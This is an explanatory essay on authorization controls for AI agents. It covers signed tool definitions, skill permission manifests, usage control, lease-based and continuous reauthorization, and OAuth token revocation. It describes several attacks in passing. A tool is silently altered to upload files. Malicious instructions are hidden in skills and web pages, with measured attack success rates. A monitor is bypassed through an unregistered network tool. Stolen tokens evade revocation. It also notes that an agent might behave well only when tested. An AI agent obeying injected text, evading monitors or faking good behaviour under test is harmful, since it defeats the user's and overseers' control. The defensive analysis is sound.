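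The proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface has the provider sign each tool definition along with a version number and the permissions the tool requires. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. When the user approves a tool, the client stores the version and a hash of the definition. When it encounters the tool again, it compares the stored values with the current ones.

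| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Same version, same hash | Continues |
| Same version, different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks the user again |
| Newer version | Asks the user again |
| Older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on its policy |

The second approval matters because the user's first approval covered only what the tool did at the time. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that asks only for internet access and permission to change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider alters it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, without changing its name or version number. A client that checks only the name won't prompt the user again. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about a tool that keeps its name and inputs but starts forwarding data to an outside service, which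 the old grant may not cover.

ETDI would not necessarily catch the wallpaper attack, because the signature covers the tool's definition and the harmful change is in its code. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its server accepts and the responses it gives. The hash reveals changes to the contract, but a provider can start uploading files without changing it, and a dishonest provider can sign anything.

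The host has to limit the damage in other ways. It can block the wallpaper tool from the documents folder, whatever the tool's definition contains. The inventory tool is harder to control because it runs on the distributor's machines. If the distributor starts passing the clinic's searches to a market research firm, the clinic can only limit what its agent sends.

Since July, an MCP server has been able to specify how long clients should cache its list of tools, which avoids repeated requests. But a client that compares tool definitions only when it fetches a new list may detect a change late.

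### Checking actions against a manifest

Agents also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that often include scripts and links to tools. The clinic might install one that explains how to compare medical suppliers. A skill can steer the agent before it calls any tool, so checking tool definitions is not enough.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the skill needs. Each entry specifies a capability, such as writing files, and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. It can also limit the capability, for instance to files in one workspace. SkillGuard combines the manifests with the workspace's default rules and the user's approvals into a policy for the session.

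When the agent tries to act, SkillGuard translates the action into one of its standard capabilities and looks it up in that policy. It refuses anything the policy doesn't authorise. The user can approve a sensitive action once, approve it for the session under the same limits, or refuse it. If the supplier skill declared only web access, an attempt to delete the clinic's order history would fail even if its input had led the model to treat deletion as part of the job.

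Shell commands are harder to classify because one command may start a script that does many things. SkillGuard has a small separate agent read the command and the script and infer which capabilities they need, so this part of the check depends on a language model's interpretation.

Pan and colleagues tested the list of capabilities on 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and found that it covered 99.93% of the objects that needed protection. They then tested three coding agents against attacks from SkillInject, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in skill files. SkillGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions that blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. With SkillGuard, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with a slight drop for one of the three, and used an average of 24.7% more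 tokens (here, the units of text that a model processes).

The attacks therefore still succeeded about half as often as before. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need narrower limits, such as lists of allowed values. For example, a skill with general permission to send web requests can send them to the supplier or to an attacker, and SkillGuard would detect the same capability in both cases.

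### The summary for Alice

A limit on what an agent may send, or to whom, can be lost even when every component enforces its own rules correctly. In the earlier example of the summary for Alice, the system's policy correctly records the permitted text and recipient, but the system then issues a token that allows sending any mail, which omits both limits.

Zhou and Zhang express what should hold as a condition on sets. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the tokens and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) all the effects those allow. Then

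α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right, and α translates what the programs do into the policy's terms. For example, α turns a message to a particular email address into a disclosure to another person, Bob. In Alice's case the right side contains one effect, sending her the summary, while the left side contains every message the account could send. The condition fails. It allows errors in the other direction, since controls that block some permitted messages cost useful work but don't exceed the grant.

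One fix is to give the mail service the missing limits and have it check them. Another is to check each message against the full grant before it reaches the service. The second fix also works with a service that can check only for a "send mail" permission, provided that the agent can't reach the service any other way. If the agent holds the token and can contact the service directly, it can bypass the check.

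Either way, the checking component needs an accurate account of what a call does. Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which would list the data an operation may read or send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. The check blocks permitted work if a contract lists too much and misses violations if it lists too little. AC4A's permission functions have the same weakness. An effect contract for the payment tool in the glove order would have it too, since "up to 20 boxes from this distributor before six o'clock" can easily become permission to make payments.

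### When the user says yes and the service says no

A service may refuse all agents, even those its own customers send. Many websites respond to suspected automated traffic with an error or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for programs. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures also keep out useful agents, and that OAuth is too much work for many small sites. They propose that each site publish a file, agent-permissions.json, stating what agents may do there.

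Each rule in the file states whether the site allows an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on particular page elements. A rule can also set conditions. In Marro and colleagues' examples, an agent may click the "Post" button up to ten times an hour and must get a person's confirmation before following links. The file can also include guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, and can link to an API, MCP server or A2A agent that the site's owner prefers agents to use. The distributor could use the file to let agents search its catalogue, require a person to confirm each order, and direct agents to its MCP server.

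The software that drives an agent's browser can check the element rules before every click, and Marro and colleagues wrote a library that supports this. The model receives the ordinary-language guidelines as text and may not follow them. Because the site writes that text, a malicious site could insert its own instructions for the model, so the agent's software has to treat the text as untrusted.

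The site enforces nothing through the file. Marro and colleagues chose this so that a small site could publish the file without running new infrastructure. They expect sites to welcome agents that comply and concentrate on blocking the others, as robots.txt has let sites do with search engines since 1994. Web scrapers often ignore robots.txt, though, and a site still has to work out which visitors are breaking the rules. The arrangement also suits a shop better than a site funded by advertising, which can lose money even to agents that comply.

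### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent may not need the service's cooperation if it works in a browser where its user is already logged in. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, shops on Amazon for its user. Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) dates the public dispute between the two companies to November 2025. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

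The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges found Amazon unlikely to win on its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). As of mid-September, therefore, Perplexity's assistant could shop on Amazon for its users. The appeals court had not decided the lawsuit itself, which was continuing when Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) covered the August ruling.

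According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court's view is that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such traffic. That conclusion seems too broad, because the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, and judged how likely Amazon was to win under particular laws. Lifting a ban on Perplexity is also different from ordering Amazon to serve Perplexity's assistant.

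### The right to send an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the dispute as a question of who should control how a customer uses an account. It considers a narrow right that would let customers authorise an agent to do what they may already do by hand, under their own identity, and withdraw the permission at any time. The right would not let the agent break through security checks or ignore rate limits.

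The case for the user is that the clinic already has an account and may order gloves with it, and using an agent changes how it orders but not its rights as a customer. Zhang and Xu add an economic argument. If the clinic spends a month adapting its agent to the distributor's site, the distributor can then shut the agent out or demand a fee, and the clinic loses the month's work if it refuses to pay. A clinic that expects this will invest less, and so will the agent's developer. A ban can also protect a platform's business from tools that compare products for the customer. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a ban on the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", in a passage quoted by MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

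The service argues that an agent's access can harm others besides its user. Agents can overload a site, skip its advertising and make fraud harder to detect. If something goes wrong, the agent's developer pays for only some of the harm and so has too little reason to prevent the rest. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The objection is strongest where an account contains other people's information. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with the Chinese messaging service WeChat, where an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what friends wrote, without the friends' consent.

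Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. An agent would have to show that its user authorised it and can revoke that authorisation, that it keeps records for an audit, and that it respects rate limits and collects no more data than it needs. A service could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still refuse uncertified agents. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this wastes less value than giving either side full control. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the result shows that their argument is coherent, but a court could not use it to estimate how much Amazon or its customers would gain. A certificate would also go out of date, as a tool's approval does, because a developer can change an agent after it is certified.

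In the glove order, if the purchasing agent has its own token for the MCP server, the distributor can refuse that token without affecting the employee's account. If the agent works through the employee's browser session, the distributor may have trouble telling the agent from the employee, and blocking the agent could lock out the employee as well.

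## Rechecking a permission while it is in use

A permission that was right when an access began can become wrong before the access ends. The clinic's budget may run out, the buyer may change the order, or the clinic may switch its purchasing agent to a different language model. None of these changes invalidates the token, so each side has to recheck whether its reasons for allowing the access still hold.

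Researchers have studied this problem since the early 2000s under the name "usage control". Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed that the system determine rights at each request, rather than fix them in advance, and keep checking them during use.

### Authorizations, obligations and conditions

The letters A, B and C in the model's name stand for three kinds of test. An authorization tests the attributes of the caller and the resource. For example, the distributor may open its stock records only to agents whose principal has a trade account. An obligation is something somebody has to do, such as filling in a form before reading a company's white paper or keeping an advertisement on screen while logged in. A condition tests the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. A system can apply any of these tests before an access,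 during it, or both.

Using a resource can also change the attributes that the tests depend on. Park and Sandhu call such attributes mutable, unlike those that only an administrator can change. For example, a music library that charges members $1 an hour can add up the time after each track if it bills them later. If they pay in advance, it has to deduct credit while the music plays, or they will hear more than they have paid for.

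Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, turned the model into logical rules. If p₁ to pₙ are the tests, the rule for a prior check is

permit ⇒ once (request ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ)

where "once" means "at some earlier moment in this access". The system may permit the access only if every test held when the request arrived. Stricter versions require the tests to hold at the moment of permission, or for the whole time between request and permission. The difference matters if the purchasing agent waits ten minutes for someone to approve an order, because under the basic rule the system could permit the order on the strength of a budget that has since run out.

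In the same notation, an ongoing check is

always (in use ∧ ¬(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) ⇒ revoke)

The prior rule limits when the system may permit an access, while the ongoing rule obliges the system to stop one as soon as any test fails. Together they take an access through these states:

| State | What happens | Who acts | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | The caller asks for access | Caller | Requested |
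| Requested | The prior check fails | System | Denied |
| Requested | The prior check passes | System | In use |
| In use | The ongoing check fails | System | Revoked |
| In use | The caller finishes | Caller | Ended |

A system can revoke an access even if the caller has done nothing wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, at most ten people may use a resource at once. When an eleventh person requests access, the system revokes one of the existing accesses, which might be the one that started first or the one that has been idle longest.

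The last row of the table is a weak point for agents because it relies on the caller to report that it has finished. If the sales agent never reports this, its access to the clinic's delivery schedule stays in use. The clinic would do better to end the access itself once the two sides have agreed on a delivery time.

The formal model by Zhang and colleagues also simplifies by assuming that every update takes effect instantly and by covering only one access at a time. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, a later paper on a successor model, still identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as hard to specify. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) call usage control the closest ancestor of their own model for agents, but point out that it did not cover callers that choose their own operations or effects in other people's systems.

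### Two checks and a spending limit

Park and Sandhu wrote that control should ideally not run only from the provider to the consumer, but they left multi-way control out of their model. Extending the ongoing check to two sides is simple on paper. If C(t) means that the clinic's tests hold at time t, and D(t) that the distributor's do, the access may continue only while

C(t) ∧ D(t)

is true. Either side can therefore end it. MAGIQ's rule that the smaller message budget applies is a special case.

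Suppose the clinic lets its purchasing agent spend $600 on gloves and delivery, and the distributor gives the clinic $800 of trade credit for goods. Gloves cost $10 a box, and the agent buys them in batches as the warehouse confirms stock.

| Minute | Request | Left of the clinic's limit | Left of the distributor's credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 boxes, $250 | $350 | $550 | Both checks pass |
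| 8 | Delivery, $90 | $260 | $550 | The clinic's check passes; the distributor's does not apply |
| 12 | 20 boxes, $200 | $60 | $350 | Both checks pass |
| 15 | 10 boxes, $100 | $60 | $350 | The clinic's check fails |

At minute 15 the distributor would have accepted the order, but the clinic's host blocks it before it leaves, so the distributor doesn't learn how much money the clinic had left. If the trade credit had run out first, the distributor's server would have refused the order however much money the clinic still had. Each side calculates and enforces its own half of the formula, and neither has to show the other its tests. But if the clinic's check fails while the distributor is already working on a request, the clinic has to tell the distributor.

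A spending limit also requires the check and the deduction to happen in one step. Suppose two of the clinic's sub-agents each find $60 left, and each orders five boxes for $50. Both checks pass, and the clinic spends $40 more than it allowed. Wei and Xiong give the simplest version of this failure, in which two agents each find that one purchase is allowed and together make two. Their remedy is a reservation, which checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. They prove that reservations preserve a shared limit if that step really is indivisible. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions and enforcement while an agent is running as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

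A user's spending limit may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's spending. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent obtains authorization, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase still goes through on the token issued before the change. OWASP recommends authorizing each action separately and limiting each permission to one task and a set time.

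### What should trigger a recheck

Checking the permission at every call is the natural starting point because each call already passes through the enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the basic unit of authorization, since identity, permission and the source of the agent's instructions all matter at that moment. A check at each call would have stopped the OWASP purchase if it had looked up the current limit instead of relying on the token alone. But it does nothing between calls. If the purchasing agent makes one call to the freight agent, which then spends ten minutes searching for a van, no check occurs during the search.

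Checking on a timer covers those gaps. If the clinic checks every five minutes and the buyer lowers the limit at minute 12, the check at minute 15 detects the change. The delay can be as long as the interval between checks, and it averages half that for changes at random moments. A shorter interval reduces the delay but adds checks, most of which detect no change.

An event can also trigger a recheck, which avoids both the wait and the wasted checks. Three events matter most in the glove order. If the buyer switches from nitrile gloves to vinyl, the job no longer needs a permission to buy nitrile gloves. When the task finishes, its permissions should end. If the agent itself changes, such as by gaining a new model, tool or stored memory, the clinic's reasons for trusting it may no longer apply.

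An event triggers a recheck only if the component that makes the access decision is notified of it. The clinic can arrange this for its own agent, but the distributor cannot see inside that agent and would have to rely on the clinic to report a change. A sensible arrangement would therefore check every call, recheck when notified of an event, and also recheck on a timer in case a notification is lost.

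### What rechecking costs

The computation is fast. In Shajari's tests, a prototype took about 1 millionth of a second to dismiss an irrelevant change and 3.6 millionths to recalculate an agent's authority after a relevant one. These times exclude network traffic, databases and the language model. A check that has to cross a network takes far longer, but the delay can still be small compared with the time the language model takes, as it is with SAGA.

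Human approval is the slowest part of rechecking a permission. If the purchasing agent makes 60 calls and the buyer spends 15 seconds on each, approving them takes 15 minutes of a 40-minute job. A buyer who has approved 50 harmless calls may well approve the next without reading it, in which case the check takes time without protecting anything. This approval fatigue is a problem for very narrow grants as well as for confirming every action, because an agent with a narrow grant soon has to ask for more. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a three-way tension: a broad grant gets the task done but gives the agent more authority than it needs, a narrow one stops useful work, and repeated confirmation wears people out. The paper lists the number of times users must reauthorize as something for a future study to measure.

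Triggers can also be too sensitive. An agent that keeps notes changes its stored state all the time, so a system that revoked a grant whenever a single byte of that state changed would often revoke the grant over harmless changes. The two designs below try to separate the changes that matter from the rest.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari starts from the evidence that justified the agent's authority and distinguishes whether that evidence is valid from whether it applies. Suppose the clinic tested its purchasing agent on 200 orders at ordinary prices. In a glove shortage, prices triple. The test results are still genuine and in date, but they don't cover a market like this one. An item of evidence e counts at time t only if

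Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent buys at reasonable prices", and the principal's policy converts the claims into authority. The principal also sets a ceiling, which the authority in force can never exceed. In the shortage, the claim about prices loses its support, and the clinic's policy might let the agent propose orders but no longer place them. When prices return to normal, the test results apply again and the agent can regain its former authority.

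The system keeps a map of dependencies to avoid recalculating everything after every change. A change that no evidence or rule depends on has no effect. Other changes lead to a recalculation, which may alter the agent's authority.

Each version of the authority has a number, which Shajari calls an epoch. The epoch goes up only when the authority expands or shrinks. An authorized action carries the epoch in which the system authorized it, and the enforcement point rejects the action if that epoch is out of date. For example, if an agent's limit falls while an order authorized under epoch 41 waits in a queue, the epoch becomes 42 and the order needs a new authorization.

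A single version number covers all of an agent's authority, so lowering the agent's spending limit also invalidates a waiting request to read stock records, which is safe but wasteful. Withdrawing approval for one particular order does not change the number, because the agent's general authority stays the same, so the withdrawal goes undetected. Shajari proposes a separate version number for such cases, but the prototype does not include it.

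The prototype is a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, within a ceiling of $30,000. When market conditions moved outside those in which the agent had been evaluated, its limit fell to $1,000 and it could no longer trade live, only propose simulated orders. It regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Given the same facts, a second policy that tolerated more risk still allowed live orders of up to $5,000, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the evidence. In other tests, changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect, while replacing the agent's model reduced its authority. An order authorized under an old epoch never reached the broker.

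These controlled scenarios show that the mechanism works as designed in one kind of software, but not how often it would prevent harm. The timings above came from a different configuration, built for security operations. The test of the old order did not cover a change that occurs after an order has left for the broker, when only a check at the commit point could help. Shajari also assumes that the agent cannot alter the policy, the records or the enforcement point, and that news of relevant changes arrives. Even test results that are genuine, current and applicable could mislead, because an agent that can tell a test from real work might behave well only in the test.

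### When the agent has changed too much

Zhang and Zhang ask whether a grant should remain valid once the agent has changed. In their model, a grant fixes three things at the start: a ceiling on the agent's possible effects, the part of that ceiling the agent may use at first, and a list, called the transition envelope, of the kinds of change that leave the grant valid. If a change outside the list occurs, an external monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. For example, if the clinic's grant doesn't allow for a change of model provider, the monitor suspends it when the provider changes, even if the agent's next action is only to buy one box of gloves.

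Their six kinds of change are below, with examples from the glove order:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model, instructions or lasting memory | The clinic switches to another model | Continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Its tools, credentials or network access | The agent gains a tool for sending email | Recalculate its authority, then narrow it or request a new grant |
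| Delegation | The agent brings in a freight agent | Give the freight agent less authority, tied to its own part of the job |
| The phase of the task | The agent moves from comparing prices to ordering | Require a check before the new phase |
| The trust placed in outside text | The agent stores a supplier's note as a rule | Record where the text came from and review it before serious effects |
| Enforcement | An update switches off the approval step | Block the agent until someone outside its control approves the update |

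A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent itself may stay the same. The purchasing agent has the same model and tools when it compares prices as when it places an order, but the order has consequences that the comparison does not. A system that monitors only the list of tools would not recheck the agent's permission when it moves from comparing to ordering.

Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can be reduced at any time but expanded only on evidence. The clinic might let the agent order without confirmation after ten correct purchases. Zhang and Zhang argue that such a record is a reasonable way to allocate authority but does not protect against an attacker, since a hijacked agent could also make ten correct purchases. The ceiling provides that protection because only a new grant from the user can raise it. Guaranteeing a stricter limit than the ceiling requires evidence that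 the agent cannot produce itself, such as a second person's signature.

The permission in force at any moment is what they call a lease. A lease usually means a permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it, but theirs runs out after a set number of protected actions. They note that a system could limit both. For each protected action a, they require

execute(a) ⇒ some live lease L is valid for a

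A valid lease must have actions left and cover the requested effects, and the agent must have changed only in permitted ways. The action must also fit the goal and phase that the user authorized, which is hard to test mechanically.

Each action has to fall entirely under one lease. Suppose the purchasing agent has one lease to read the clinic's staff rota and another to send messages to the distributor. A single call that reads the rota and sends it to the distributor would need both leases, so the monitor refuses it. Without this rule, two narrow permissions could combine into one that nobody meant to give. The rule is weaker against two separate calls, because the agent could read the rota under the first lease and then describe it in a message under the second. Preventing that requires methods outside this model that track where the information goes.

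The main result is a proof that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings its users set. The core of it is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ authority in force ⊆ ceiling

The proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent cannot modify the monitor, that delegated authority only narrows, and that the monitor applies its rules correctly. It also assumes that the monitor never underestimates what the agent can do, which is the hardest assumption to meet. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which it fails. A coding agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs tests, which it has permission to do, and the test runner sends the results to an outside server. The monitor approves every run because it has no record of the network tool, so this can happen any number of times.

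*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* contains no experiments, so it is not known how often grants would lapse unnecessarily. The list of permitted changes is difficult to write because changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, adding a software package and then editing a configuration file might open a connection that neither change would open alone.

Shajari's design would have the clinic respond to a new model by checking which of its tests still apply and reducing the agent's authority accordingly. Zhang and Zhang's would have it check whether the grant allowed for a new model, and suspend the grant if not. Zhang and Zhang's check is easier to do quickly, but Shajari's gives a better idea of what the agent should be allowed to do next. A clinic could use both, suspending the old grant and then using the results of the tests that still apply to set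 the terms of a new one.

### Continue, narrow, pause or end

In the basic usage-control model, the system can respond to a failed ongoing check only by revoking the access. Agents often need a less drastic response. At minute 15 of the glove order, when the agent wants to spend $100 but has $60 left, the clinic has four options.

It can let the agent continue any work the failed check doesn't concern, such as reading stock records. It can narrow the permission to buy, so that the agent can order up to six boxes instead of ten. It can pause the $100 order until the buyer approves a higher limit. Or it can end the agent's access, which makes sense if the buyer has cancelled the job but would be excessive for a $40 shortfall.

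Shajari divides the pause into two decisions, neither of which lets the action run. "Hold" means that a requirement is still missing, such as a compliance check on an order, and "escalate" means that a person or another authority has to decide. Narrowing changes the agent's general authority rather than the answer to one request, and it can affect several limits at once. In the trading test, the agent lost its live orders and nine-tenths of its spending limit but could still make proposals.

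When both sides recheck a permission during use, the stricter outcome should apply at each moment. If the clinic narrows the order to six boxes while the distributor pauses it to confirm the trade account, nothing ships during the pause, and the six-box limit still applies afterwards. If the clinic permits only vinyl gloves and the distributor will supply only nitrile, each restriction is reasonable on its own, but together they leave no permitted purchase, so the access should end.

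Narrowing a permission can fail if it limits only the size of each order. An agent that may spend $60 at a time can split a $100 order in two, so the limit must also cover the total.

Conditions can change while a paused agent waits for approval. Suppose the buyer approves ten boxes for $100, but by then the price has risen to $12 a box. If the agent resumes and buys the ten boxes, it spends $120 when the buyer approved only $100. Under Shajari's design, a held action needs a new decision before it can run. Shajari also proposes tying each authorization to a hash of the action's details, so that a changed price would invalidate the authorization, but has not built this into the prototype.

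## How a withdrawn permission reaches the party that enforces it

Suppose the clinic suspects at minute 12 that its purchasing agent is following instructions planted on a web page, so it withdraws the agent's permission to order from the distributor. The distributor's MCP server can refuse the agent's next order, but it will keep accepting the agent's token until it receives notice of the withdrawal. The exposure window is the time from the decision to withdraw a permission until nobody can use that permission.

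The clinic can wait for the token to expire, or it can notify the authorization server that issued it. The distributor's server can check the token with the authorization server each time the agent presents it, or the authorization server can notify the distributor's server. The clinic can also keep the real token in a separate component that forwards the agent's requests until the clinic switches that component off.

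### Expiry and leases

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they hold their permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature. The distributor's server can validate such a token with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. That check therefore can't detect changes the issuer has made since signing the token, such as withdrawing a permission.

The client often also has a refresh token, which it exchanges at the issuer for a new access token when the old one expires. After a withdrawal, the issuer refuses this exchange, so the client can keep using its current access token only until it expires. In Entra ID, Microsoft's login and authorization service, an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens may wait up to 90 minutes for the last access token to stop working, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2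 of 4)* (2026).

Renewable tokens of this kind are leases, which Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent. A file server promised a client that nobody would change a file during the lease without the client's consent. If the client crashed, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out. The clinic can likewise end its agent's access by not renewing the token, even if the agent has stopped responding. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that credentials needing regular renewal also limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing contact with its controller.

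Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes that a credential expire no later than the task it serves, and that each renewal check the task's original limits and any restrictions added since. For the glove order, the issuer might renew five-minute tokens for at most 40 minutes. A hijacked agent would lose its access within five minutes of the clinic's decision to withdraw it, and by minute 40 even if nobody noticed the hijacking. A cap on requests, like the one in SAGA's tokens, also limits how much a very fast agent can do in that time.

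Short leases make the agent depend more on the issuer, because a slow or unavailable issuer can interrupt work at every renewal. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and reports in its documentation that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

### Revoking the token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an address at the authorization server where a client can cancel its own token. The clinic's host sends the token there with its client credentials. The authorization server checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to this client, and invalidates it. If the host sent a refresh token and the server supports revoking access tokens, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. The server then returns status code 200. If it returns 503 instead, the host must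 assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

Only the client that holds the token can use this procedure. A clinic manager who has no access to the host would have to withdraw consent at the authorization server in some other way. The distributor isn't the client either, so it would have to get the authorization server to invalidate the token under the server's own rules.

The larger limitation is that the revocation request goes only to the issuer. If the distributor's server checks tokens offline, it will accept the revoked token until the token expires, so revocation does not shorten the exposure window. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that immediate revocation of a self-contained token requires some further contact between issuer and service, for which no standard existed in 2013. A later draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that services could download regularly,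 but Insinuator reports that the draft expired without adoption. A revocation may also reach some of the issuer's own machines later than others.

Revoking one token can also leave credentials derived from it in use.

### Asking the issuer at each use

Some access tokens are strings that the distributor's server can't interpret without looking them up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a server can ask the issuer about such a token, or about a self-contained one. When the agent presents its token, the server sends it to the issuer and proves its own identity, which prevents strangers from testing guessed tokens. The issuer checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this server may accept it, then replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token, it can add details such as the scopes and the expiry time.

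The issuer should not disclose why a token is inactive. This keeps information from outsiders, but it also prevents the distributor's server from distinguishing a token the clinic has revoked from one that has expired. The server rejects both, and the agent's client will probably try to renew the token. The withdrawal therefore has to cover the refresh token too, or the agent will return with a new access token.

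If the server checks the token with its issuer at every call (introspection), the exposure window shrinks to about one network round trip. The server may store the answer for a while to reduce traffic, but a revoked token then keeps working for as long as the server relies on that answer. Richer forbids storing an answer past the token's expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive systems store none. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's stated reason is that contacting the issuer at every call takes too many resources and doesn't scale.

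### Sending a notice to the service

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for organisations to notify each other of security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers events that affect an access in progress, such as the revocation of a session. Microsoft based a feature of Entra ID called continuous access evaluation on this profile and made it generally available in January 2022. Microsoft describes a revocation as follows:

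1. A client that supports the feature obtains an access token from Entra ID.
2. An administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, and Entra ID sends a revocation event to the service.
3. The client presents its access token, which has not expired.
4. The service finds the event for this user and refuses access. Its reply tells the client to get a new token instead of reusing the stored one.
5. The client returns to Entra ID, which reconsiders the access and asks the user to log in again.

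The service can also send information the other way, for instance when the client's network address changes.

A revocation reaches the service only if both the service and the client support the feature. Insinuator obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's services and found that 33 supported it. Other companies have no public interface for adding it to their services, so if the distributor used Entra ID to protect its MCP server, that server would receive no events. The client must also request the right kind of token, and even Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary ones. A thief with a stolen refresh token that isn't tied to a device can request an ordinary token to avoid the events.

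Microsoft excludes guest accounts from the feature, which leaves a further gap in access between organisations. The distributor might give the clinic's buyer such an account in its own Entra directory.

### Delays in Microsoft's system

Insinuator tested eight events at four services, three times each, and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. With so few trials, the measured delays are only a rough guide.

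| What changes | Delay that Microsoft documents | Delay that Insinuator measured |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes its tokens | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams; up to 5 minutes at Exchange |
| The client moves to a forbidden network address | None | 0 seconds in every trial |
| Entra ID rates the user as high-risk | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes, even at the faster services |
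| An administrator changes a policy or a group's members | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes | Not tested |

The network check is immediate because the service already has a copy of the location policy and can see the client's address, so it doesn't have to wait for a notice. Changes to the policy take effect slowly because the new version first has to reach every service that keeps a copy. If the clinic narrows an agent's access by taking its account out of a group, the change could take a day to have an effect, whereas ending the agent's access by revoking all of its tokens should take minutes. For urgent changes, Microsoft recommends that administrators revoke the user's sessions, which forces a fresh decision under the new rules.

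A mistaken withdrawal also takes time to reverse. If an administrator disables an account and re-enables it right away, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

Microsoft gives participating clients tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of about one hour. It reasons that expiry matters less now that events end access when necessary. But if a change triggers no event, a stolen token of this kind can remain usable for more than a day. Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's sample issued such tokens.

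The feature can cover programs as well as people. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a connector whose long-running jobs fail if someone disables the connector's Entra identity while a job is running.

### An intermediary that holds the real token

In a capability system, holding a reference to an object is itself the permission to use it, and nobody can take the reference back from the holder. Programmers get around this by giving the other party a reference to a revocable forwarder, a small intermediary that passes requests on to the real object. They keep a switch that stops the forwarding.

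The clinic could do the same with the distributor's token. A gateway on the clinic's side stores the token, and the purchasing agent can send requests only to that gateway. The gateway attaches the token and forwards each request. When the clinic turns the switch at minute 12, the next request fails, even if the token hasn't expired and the issuer doesn't respond. Under Silverlock's model, the software around the agent similarly holds a secret key that the token can't be used without, and the language model never receives that key. The distributor can also put its own gateway in front of its stock records, and either gateway can then end the access.

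The switch has no effect on requests the gateway has already forwarded. It also doesn't stop an agent that has another route to the distributor or has obtained the real token, for example from an error message.

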